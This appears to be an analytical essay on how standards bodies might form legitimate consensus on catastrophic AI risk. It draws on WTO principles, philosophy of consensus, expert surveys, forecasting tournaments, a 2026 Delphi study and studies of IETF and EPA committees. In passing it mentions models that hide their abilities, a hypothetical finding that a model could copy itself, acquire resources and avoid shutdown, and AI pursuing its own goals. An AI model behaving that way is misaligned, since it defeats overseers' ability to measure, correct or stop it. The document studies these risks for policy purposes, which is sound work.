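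Results don't settle whether a consensus on catastrophic AI risk was legitimate. A committee that sets a standard for electrical plugs can check whether the plugs fit. But if a committee adopts a safeguard against loss of control and no catastrophe follows, the worried members will credit the safeguard and the doubters will say there was nothing to prevent. The committee can measure narrower things, such as how often a test detects a model that hides its abilities, but doubters need not accept that these measurements matter.

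In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Vivien Schmidt (2010) added a third kind of legitimacy to those based on participation and results. She called it "throughput", and it concerns how a body turns demands into decisions. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. Participation and results can partly compensate for each other, since people may accept an unrepresentative body that solves their problem. Good procedure cannot compensate for a lack of either, but bad procedure can discredit both. The four criteria can conflict, since an open body may fill up with one kind of participant, such as business. Companies hold a large share of the seats on the European AI committee.

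Procedure is still the best basis for legitimacy in a divided body, because members can check whether the chair published the drafts and answered the objections even if they disagree about the hazard. But they can't conclude from those checks that the rule is good.

### The World Trade Organization's six principles

In trade law, procedure can give a standard legal weight. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has an Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which aims to stop countries from using product rules as disguised protectionism. As Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, explain, it obliges governments to base their regulations on international standards, with some freedom over which standard they choose and how they use it. In 2000 the committee of member governments that oversees the agreement adopted six principles for developing such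 standards:

- Transparency: the body publishes its plans and drafts and leaves time for comments.
- Openness: relevant bodies from every WTO member can join without discrimination.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no supplier, country or region, and the body tries to reconcile conflicting arguments.
- Effectiveness and relevance: standards meet regulatory or market needs and keep up with science and technology.
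- Coherence: bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
- Development dimension: bodies help developing countries to take part.

Weiss (2016) stressed that under this decision the process makes a standard international, whatever the name of the body that wrote it. The process mattered in a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, when the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat the rules of a dolphin conservation programme as an international standard because new countries could join only if the existing parties agreed to invite them. ISO/IEC JTC 1 is the joint committee for information technology, and its work includes AI. Its *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* presents the Directives as a way to safeguard the six principles.

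The principles give little help to a committee split over a hazard. Openness here means openness to countries, so a committee could admit every country and still hear only one side of the dispute. Relevance does concern the substance, but both sides can appeal to it. A doubter will say that a clause on loss of control meets no regulatory or market need, and a worried delegate will say that omitting it ignores scientific developments.

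### Who gets a seat

If a body gives each side of the dispute the same number of seats, a view held by only one expert in twenty will look to outsiders like the view of half the field. Journalists made this mistake for years by pairing climate scientists with sceptics.

A panel's seats could be allocated in proportion to expert opinion, but then somebody has to decide who counts as an expert. Researchers who work on AI safety know the arguments about loss of control best, and many of them chose the subject because they already thought the danger was serious. Engineers who build the models know the systems best, and many work for companies that a strict rule would hurt. Sociologists who study automated decisions know the most about present harms, and many of them think attention should go there. Each group has a reasonable claim to expertise, so the choice among them largely determines what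 the panel will conclude.

Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* reviews the work of Helen Longino, who thinks agreement counts as knowledge if the community has public venues for criticism, responds to that criticism, shares standards for judging theories, and gives people a say based only on their ability and relevant expertise. Alvin Goldman objected that creationists with their own journals could meet these norms on a loose reading, while biologists who ignore creationists would break them on a strict one. The norms work only once we know who counts as a peer. Credentials are the usual shortcut for deciding that, but they fail in AI because Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award and disagree about catastrophe.

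### When agreement is evidence of truth

Experts can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the truth. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller cites an example from the historian and philosopher of science John Beatty. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The leading geneticists who drafted it disagreed seriously about safe doses but hid this in the text. They feared that physicists would take over the subject if they looked divided, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

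Miller's proposal is to treat a consensus as knowledge only if knowledge is the best explanation of it. That means ruling out three other explanations. The experts may have agreed for tactical reasons, as in 1956. They may be right by luck, like somebody who reads the correct time from a broken watch. Or a shared bias or misleading evidence may keep pushing them towards the same mistake. Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold together, each of them a matter of degree:

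- Social calibration: the experts use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms.
- Apparent consilience of evidence: several different kinds of evidence seem to point the same way.
- Social diversity: the people who agree differ in background, employer, politics and so on.

Miller illustrates the need for diversity with a hypothetical case in which population studies, animal experiments and laboratory work all find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies paid for all of them. The evidence looks varied, but the conclusion could easily be false. Jacob Stegenga disagrees. He thinks better methods for assessing evidence can serve the purpose Miller gives to diversity, and that too much diversity makes it harder to hold people to a common assessment.

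Calibration is the condition most obviously missing for catastrophic AI risk. Stix and Maas (2021) point out in *Bridging the Gap* that researchers disagree about which data and arguments are admissible. Some see the failures of existing models as small-scale versions of what could go wrong with much stronger ones, while others consider the extrapolation unwarranted. So a panel's members might agree on a sentence such as "models sometimes pursue unintended goals" but draw opposite conclusions from it. The panel would also need diverse members, because agreement among company researchers that there is no danger would be weak evidence, for the reason the tobacco example gives. So would agreement that the danger is grave among people who entered the field because they feared it.

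The timing of a consensus statement also matters. Miriam Solomon studied the consensus conferences that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held on disputed medical questions. She argued that a consensus statement is premature while the evidence is insufficient and redundant once it is clear, so a conference helps only in between, and that the NIH usually held its conferences outside that period. Other philosophers reply that a panel can usefully answer questions that officials ask but researchers never do. By Solomon's standard, a statement on whether loss of control will happen is premature, but one on how well current tests work may not be.

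### Visible dissent and the case for one voice

Beatty and Alfred Moore argued in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that a group of scientists does not need unanimity to speak with authority. Good criticism has to come from people who really hold the dissenting view, and such people may never give in. The group should instead seek agreement that the deliberation was adequate, so that even those who still disagree accept the result as the group's position. If the losing side says in public that it got a proper hearing, outsiders learn that the majority's case has met serious opposition. The IETF's rough consensus is similar, but its chair decides whether an objection has been answered, while Beatty and Moore's proposal needs the dissenters themselves to agree that the deliberation was adequate. Miller, in the review, doubts that the idea is realistic. A dissenter who thinks the majority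 is risking human extinction may be unwilling to endorse the process.

*Minority Reports* (Dang 2023) proposes that groups unable to reach a consensus publish a signed dissent next to the majority's text, much as the US Supreme Court does. The majority then has to write more carefully, and readers can see which parts of the evidence are in dispute. A consensus text, by contrast, tends to shrink to what everyone can accept. Dang answers the worry that dissents would multiply by citing the NIH programme, which allowed minority reports and produced three of them alongside more than 160 consensus reports between 1977 and 2013. The low number may also reflect pressure on panellists to agree, and Dang accepts that scientific norms still strongly favour agreement.

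The opposing case starts from what policymakers need. An official who has to approve or reject a rule by a deadline cannot settle a dispute between two professors, and will probably treat an open split as a reason to wait. Dang cites research by Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen which found that even modest scientific dissent weakens public support for environmental policy. Industries have exploited this by funding efforts to create doubt about tobacco and climate change. Stix and Maas add that officials may come to see a quarrelling research community as a set of interest groups. They contrast the public feud that reduced nanotechnology to a caricature in 2003 with the work of scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists maintained a high level of agreement on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the 1972 treaty.

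These harms are real, but they come from the disagreement itself, and a panel can avoid them only if it can keep the disagreement private. The geneticists of 1956 could do that for a while, but an AI panel can't, because its potential members have argued about catastrophe in newspapers for years. A panel that pretended otherwise would mostly damage itself. Paid dissent is a harder problem. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner propose that dissent does harm when wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, it protects producers at the public's expense, and the risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people. A company-funded paper that dismissed loss of control might meet most of these conditions. But research on systems that do not yet exist has few established standards to break, so the test won't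 distinguish a hired sceptic from an honest one. If dissents are signed, as Dang suggests, readers at least know who is dissenting, though Dang concedes that this remedy fails if special interests have already captured the whole community.

### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing why

A divided body may do better to stop arguing about reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people agree on a practical outcome without settling the theory behind it. Judges often agree on who should win a case without sharing a theory of the constitution. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed on a list of rights although they disagreed about where rights come from.

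Stix and Maas proposed this approach for researchers who worry about present harms from AI and those who worry about its long-term effects. They think it fits where the underlying dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is a norm that researchers should consider how others might misuse their work before releasing it. Both groups can vote for a clause containing this norm, the first because of fraud, disinformation and the abuse of vulnerable people, and the second because open publication might one day spread dangerous capabilities.

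Agreement on the clause can break down when its burden grows. In the support condition above, suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and a review before release would remove a fifth of the risk. A delegate who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent expects 0.2 units of benefit from the lower risk, plus, say, 4 units from less fraud and abuse. A delegate who puts it at 10 per cent and gives present harms no weight expects 20 units. If the review imposes a burden of 1 unit, both support it. If models improve and the review begins to hold up releases for months, the burden may rise to 10. The first delegate withdraws support once it exceeds 4.2, while the second still supports the rule at 10. Neither had any reason to mention a limit when they agreed, so the split surprises both.

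Stix and Maas accept that such agreements can be brittle in this way, since nobody has worked out the conditions under which they end. They regard the agreements as a stopgap and warn that a quick deal on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both camps to a better one. Their worst case is an agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and hides the dispute. They therefore want the agreement tied to something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. That is good advice, but a concrete measure is harder to agree on because its burdens are visible. A committee could reduce the problem by writing a review date or a cost ceiling into the text, so that the parties find out early where they disagree.

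### A consensus process at NeurIPS

Bommasani proposed in 2025 that NeurIPS, the largest and best-known AI research conference, should run a process for forming scientific consensus on AI policy. The argument rests on two of the grounds already discussed. A process is legitimate if the participants are experts and other experts can easily join, and its result is credible if it reflects evidence and nobody coerced the participants. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, and officials recognise its reputation. Government summits bring officials together but are not detached from politics. At the first summit, in 2023, the US vice president spoke of threats to all of humanity. At the 2025 summit in Paris, the next vice president said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN set up a scientific panel, and added in a footnote that the panel's exact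 function was still unclear.

The suggested pilots are modest: a year-round working group, a special track for papers that try to resolve conflicting findings, and debates at the conference with surveys of attendees before and after. Bommasani would start with questions that depend mainly on technical knowledge, such as which tests of a model count as the state of the art, a phrase the EU's AI Act uses without settling its meaning, and whether the computing power used in training is a sensible way to decide which models a law covers. Companies fund much of the conference and help lead it, which Bommasani thinks it can manage with conflict-of-interest rules like those for its reviewers. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can hand a paper to someone else, but there may be few experts on the most advanced models without ties to the companies that build them.

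Bommasani gives three replies to the objection that the field is too divided for consensus. First, climate scientists also disagreed fiercely and reached consensus through sustained effort, so AI researchers should try before they give up. Second, people who disagree about fundamentals can still find common ground, such as the need for better ways to measure what models do. Third, they can agree on how to reduce an uncertainty before it is resolved. Researchers who disagree about the danger of openly released models, for instance, broadly accept that they should measure "marginal" risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it.

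The second and third replies are persuasive for tests and thresholds. They are less persuasive for catastrophic risk, where experts may agree on a measurement and still dispute what evidence is admissible. Bommasani also reports a criticism that the search for consensus in climate assessments favours expected, quantified outcomes and can play down extreme ones, and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A working group at NeurIPS might therefore write a sound text on evaluations but include almost nothing about loss of control. The surveys could still show how much the attendees disagree.

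## Surveys and forecasting studies of expert disagreement

Researchers have surveyed AI experts about the risk of catastrophe since 2016, and since 2022 they have also had people who disagree debate it for weeks. The surveys give an idea of how far apart experts are, and the debates tested whether long discussion brings them closer. On the whole it did not, although events outside the debates have changed some minds.

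### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. About 15 per cent of those contacted, or 2,778 people, responded. Most of the questions repeated those of surveys in 2016 and 2022. The earlier surveys covered only NeurIPS and ICML, but in 2023 respondents from those two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the wider sample probably doesn't distort comparisons over time.

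Respondents divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. The median respondent gave the worst outcome 5 per cent, the same as in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents directly for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was again 5 per cent. They asked another group for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. This narrower question should have produced the lower number, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could lead to that outcome.

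The spread of estimates matters more to a committee than the median. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A committee drawn at random from these researchers would split roughly evenly on whether the risk is at least 10 per cent.

Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues changed their views on timing a great deal from one survey to the next, though their views on risk stayed about the same. As a group, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey one year before. When asked a similar-sounding question about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

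Low response rates make all these figures uncertain, since people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Baobao Zhang and colleagues report a 2019 survey sent to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences, and compare those who answered with those who did not. Respondents had fewer influential publications and were more likely to work at universities, so the survey under-represented company researchers, the people most likely to attend a standards committee. Only 373 people answered its question about the long-run effects of human-level AI.

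### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups of participants, 89 experts who had studied AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens or existential risk in general, and 80 "superforecasters" who had excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about world politics. Participants worked alone at first and then in teams, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for written reasons that helped others forecast better.

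In this tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave AI a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 and 0.38 per cent. Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about nuclear war and pathogens, but the gap was much larger for AI. Most of that gap remained after four months in which participants had incentives to persuade each other.

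One explanation from critics was that some superforecasters may never have encountered the arguments about AI, and that a few months was too little time to absorb them with dozens of other questions to answer. Other critics doubted that the experts knew much about machine learning, or said that people had stopped commenting as the tournament went on.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute designed a second study to answer these complaints. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists whom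 the study team expected to put the chance above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. Participants read background material, debated on a forum, and had a call every two weeks with someone from the other side. On each call they had to summarise the other person's view before looking for questions that might settle the dispute. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

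| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small change in the concerned group's forecasts had little to do with the debate. Six members lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release that spring. Only one cited something like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

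At the end, the researchers asked each side to state the other's best arguments, and the answers closely matched what the other side had written for itself. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, although some participants still complained of it. The study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

The researchers chose participants who strongly disagreed, so the gap between the medians can't be generalised to the field as a whole. Views also varied considerably within each group. By the end, the most worried sceptic's estimate was 2 per cent and the least worried concerned participant's was 2.4 per cent, so these two were closer to each other than to most of their own groups.

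### Why argument moved people so little

The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become. Sceptics gave a median 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100.

The sceptics and the concerned group started from different base rates. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human being would take a long series of unlikely steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Arguments that assume one of these starting points have little force for people who hold the other. The sceptics also distrusted forecasts based on chains of theoretical steps, so adding another well-reasoned step made the case look weaker to them.

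Timing divided them even more. The researchers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with the kind of dominance over humans that humans had over other animals in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40 per cent, and the sceptics 30 per cent, to a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. This agreement is of limited help to a committee deciding whether to write a rule now, because that decision depends on what happens in the coming decades.

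The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the gap between sceptics and concerned participants. When the researchers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median estimate rose to 1 per cent among sceptics and 32 per cent among concerned participants.

The groups also disagreed about how society would respond to AI risks. Sceptics thought people would notice dangers early and deal with them, as they had with other technologies, while the concerned group thought competition would make companies careless. This complicates rulemaking because members' forecasts depend partly on the rules they expect the body to adopt. A delegate who expects good rules may estimate a low risk, then vote against those rules because of that estimate.

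### Questions that might change minds

Participants and staff proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change people's estimates for 2100. The researchers collected quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four.

One of the questions with the most influence on both groups' estimates was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimates because it would give them observed evidence for a theoretical argument. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

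The expected effect is so small because a person's current estimate must equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Otherwise, they should already have changed their mind. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative question with a concerned person who puts the risk at 25 per cent. If an event with a 20 per cent chance happens, this person's estimate falls to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7 per cent. So four times out of five, the answer moves them by less than five points. A sceptic at 0.1 per cent is even more constrained, and cannot consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of moving above 1 per cent.

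Apart from the METR question, the two groups wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about progress in research on preventing misalignment, while the sceptics wanted to see whether lethal technologies advanced and whether AI systems sought power in harmful ways. Much of the research that would change one group's level of concern would therefore not change the other's. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, though often debated, were weak cruxes.

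Both groups also thought it would be highly informative to learn whether their peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people would take this as a sign of surprising new evidence, though they could also simply be deferring to their peers. In a committee, one respected sceptic who changes position may therefore influence other members more than another technical paper would.

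A committee might also write a clause that takes effect when a named tester reports a certain result. The clause would have to define that result very precisely. Someone who expects dangerous AI reads "resists being shut down" and imagines a system holding off a government, while a sceptic imagines a minor laboratory finding that only technically meets the definition. They could both agree to the clause and then argue over it once the tester reported the result.

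### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models reached on three tests. Experts had given 21.4 per cent and superforecasters 9.3 per cent for MATH, a set of competition problems; 25 and 7.2 per cent for MMLU, exam questions from many subjects; and 43.5 and 20.1 per cent for QuALITY, a reading test. An AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025; experts had expected this in 2030 and superforecasters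 in 2035.

These results weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe because of their forecasting record. That record came mostly from political questions that resolved within two years, and their accuracy did not extend to AI progress. But the results don't show that the experts are right about extinction. The sceptics of 2023 already expected very capable AI this century and still thought catastrophe unlikely, so learning that such AI will come sooner addresses only part of their argument.

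### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

Since mid-2025 the institute has regularly surveyed computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to uncertainty within each expert's own forecast.

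The panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can detect changes of mind. In its first survey and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average expert moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months. Nobody had organised a debate between them, so news about AI probably caused most of the narrowing. Three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

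By then the superforecasters no longer seemed more cautious than the experts. Their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, against 2050 for the experts, and both groups gave it an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century. The term here means AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about AI catastrophe, using the tournament's threshold of a tenth of humanity dying within five years. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08 and 1 per cent. Experts who expected fewer deaths often argued that smaller disasters would come first and push governments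 to act, which continues the earlier disagreement about how society would respond.

The fivefold difference may be compatible with the earlier finding that progress in capabilities was a weak crux, because the slow and rapid scenarios are much further apart than two scores on a test. In the slow scenario, AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

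Experts and superforecasters nearly agree on the likelihood of smaller AI disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. The public's median was 35 per cent. A committee that cannot agree about extinction could probably still agree that failures on this scale warrant a rule.

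A reader who commented on *Introducing LEAP* noticed that the institute had reported the panel's early scenario results as plain probabilities, although participants had forecast which of three scenarios would match reality best. A scenario can be the best match without coming true. The institute agreed to correct the wording.

### The 2026 Delphi study

In a Delphi study, researchers ask experts the same questions several times. Between rounds, they show each expert the others' answers and reasons, without names. The method is meant to provide some of the benefits of discussion without the pressure to agree with a famous colleague.

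Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited from a database of published authors, conference attendees and people recommended by colleagues. They also used nominations by participants, targeted outreach and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 20 per cent completed the survey. Participants needed two years' work on AI risk or governance, or three substantial publications. About four-fifths came from Europe or North America, and only nine worked for a leading AI company.

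The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, participants saw the previous round's results and comments and could revise their answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 participants. The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for the five years to September 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as now, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

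| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophic harm, no new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks reached 10 per cent without new precautions, compared with five with them, including environmental harm and the effect on inequality and jobs. No risk fell below 5 per cent.

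These numbers are much higher than the 0.08 to 1 per cent for 2030 from the institute's panel, but the two studies count different events. A disaster has to kill about 800 million people to count in the panel, while a $100 billion loss is enough here. The table also gives means, which a minority can pull upwards. If four-fifths of the experts had answered 5 per cent and the rest 87.5, the mean would still be 21.5. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risks, and then rate the ones they specialise in, are probably more worried than their peers.

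The researchers counted a rating as consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60 per cent (according to the main text) or more than half (according to the supplement) matched the median exactly. With 40 raters and a median of 5, at least 36 would have to answer 4 or 5, and at least 25 (or 21, using the supplement's threshold) would have to answer 5.

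They applied the consensus rule only to who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They did not apply it to severity because they considered consensus thresholds unsuitable for probability distributions, so they did not classify any of the 24 risks as having or lacking consensus on how dangerous it is.

The experts agreed much more readily about people and institutions. For most risks, they reached consensus that developers of general-purpose AI bear high or primary responsibility. They also agreed, for most risks, that users and the affected public are highly vulnerable and that the companies supplying computing power and data are not. The consensus rule was met by 81 per cent of ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", against 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". This is a strong result because the rule is harder to meet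 at the end of the scale, where only two answers lie within one point of the median, than in the middle, where three do.

Governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the study treats as one group, also received high responsibility ratings for nearly every risk. So the panel expects standards bodies to act even though its members disagree about the size of the danger. This resembles the agreement without shared reasons that Stix and Maas recommended, but it is more limited because panel members did not have to say what the action should be or who would pay for it.

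On severity, the experts disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level, particularly for risks without a historical record, such as AI with its own goals. On that risk, one participant expected that by 2030 models would handle engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, enough for a sustained attack on infrastructure. Another wrote that any harm would come from human values in the model, because AI has no goals of its own. Reading such comments changed some answers. One participant revised their scores for competition between developers after deciding that companies in a hurry might cut corners on safety. But Saeri and colleagues conclude that the method exposed these disagreements without resolving them. The survey pre-filled participants' earlier answers, which saved time but may have made it easier to leave them unchanged.

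### Private forecasts and negotiating positions

Participants in these studies risked little by being candid. Those in the Delphi study were anonymous to one another, those in the adversarial collaboration appear under pseudonyms in the published report, and the tournament rewarded accuracy. Delegates to a standards committee have less reason to be candid because they speak for a country or an employer, often in front of competitors. If weeks of friendly discussion did not make private estimates converge, negotiation is unlikely to do so.

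However, a committee may not need its members' estimates to converge. Many of the sceptics found their own estimates worrying. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that 60 per cent of humanity would die. Under the support condition, the second sceptic is right about any measure whose burdens are small enough to justify adopting it at 1 per cent. The researchers asked people what they believed and what would change their minds, but did not ask the two camps to write a rule together.

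## Statistical studies of consensus committees

Economists and legal scholars have studied how people with opposing stakes write rules together. Their most detailed data come from internet standards and US environmental regulation. In both, agreement was often slow and did not always last, though participants mostly valued the experience.

### Commercial stakes at the IETF

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012) linked a slowdown in standard setting at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) to conflicts over who would profit from a standard. In 1990, about a hundred people attended IETF meetings, and a third came from companies that sold equipment. By 2001, more than 80 per cent of participants worked in the private sector, and new standards were taking longer.

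In the manuscript of that article, Simcoe (2010) tracked 2,601 proposals that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial interest with a "suit-to-beard ratio", the percentage of email domains on a working group's mailing list that belonged to companies. Groups with higher ratios were slower, but that alone is weak evidence that commercial interest slowed them, because companies may have joined the groups with the hardest technical problems.

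Simcoe therefore compared the IETF's standards with the "informational" and "experimental" documents it also publishes. These go through the same review, often in the same working group, but nobody has to follow them. He assumed that companies fight over standards but not over the other documents. A hard technology or a slow chair should delay both kinds, so if standards take longer relative to the other documents when commercial interest is greater, the extra delay probably comes from companies fighting.

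The gap did widen. Each percentage point increase in the commercial share of a group's domains added about 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the other documents. That share rose by 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight months of extra deliberation for a typical standard. The average standard took 774 days.

The effect fell to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group. He also worried that authors might give up on a contested standard and publish it as an informational document, as happened to one protocol after 48 revisions. To account for this, he treated words such as "must" and "shall" in the first draft as a sign that the authors had originally wanted a standard, and the estimate rose to 12.3 days, with a wide margin of error. The effect was largest for the software closest to users, where companies were inventing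 fastest and had most to lose.

The design makes a causal reading plausible, but companies join working groups when a standard matters to their products, and such a standard may need more careful work even without conflict. Simcoe's second measure of conflict, based on the patents held by the authors' employers, had a small and uncertain effect on the gap. The evidence that commercial stakes slow agreement is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect.

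Some of the delay may have been useful. In Simcoe's model, proposals improve while the committee talks, whereas in the war-of-attrition model discussed earlier they never change. Waiting becomes excessive only if members gain privately from winning and cannot cheaply compensate the losers. An earlier draft of the study found that later documents cited slow standards more often. The delay may have improved those standards, or they may have been more important from the start.

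### Drafting regulations by consensus

A US agency normally publishes a proposed regulation, invites comments and then issues a final version. Anyone harmed by the final version can challenge it in court. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency first sets up a committee of its own staff, companies, campaign groups and other affected parties to agree on the proposal. Consensus means unanimity unless the members unanimously agree to a lower threshold. The agency then usually publishes the agreed text for comment, as it would any other proposal.

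Philip Harter, a lawyer, did the most to develop the idea in the early 1980s. According to *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023), he wanted an open process so that no important interest was left out. The agency's representative could negotiate freely but not give orders, and could explain what the agency would probably do if the talks failed, so that everyone knew this before deciding how hard to bargain.

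Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits, and Congress endorsed the method in 1990. In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) examined whether it had delivered either. By the end of 1996, federal agencies had completed only 35 negotiated rules, or 0.07 per cent of the rules they had issued since 1983. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had completed twelve, the most of any agency, so Coglianese compared those with EPA rules in general.

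| | Negotiated EPA rules | EPA rules in general |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, completed rules | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Average time if three unfinished negotiated rules had ended in December 1996 | 1,129 days | 1,108 days |
| Challenged in court, all significant rules | 6 of 12 | 35% |
| Challenged in court, costliest ("major") rules | 3 of 4 | 57% |
| Challenged in court, other significant rules | 3 of 8 | 30% |

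For rules in general, the figures on time cover rules that the EPA began between 1986 and 1989, and those on court challenges cover significant rules under two large environmental laws, mostly from 1980 to 1991.

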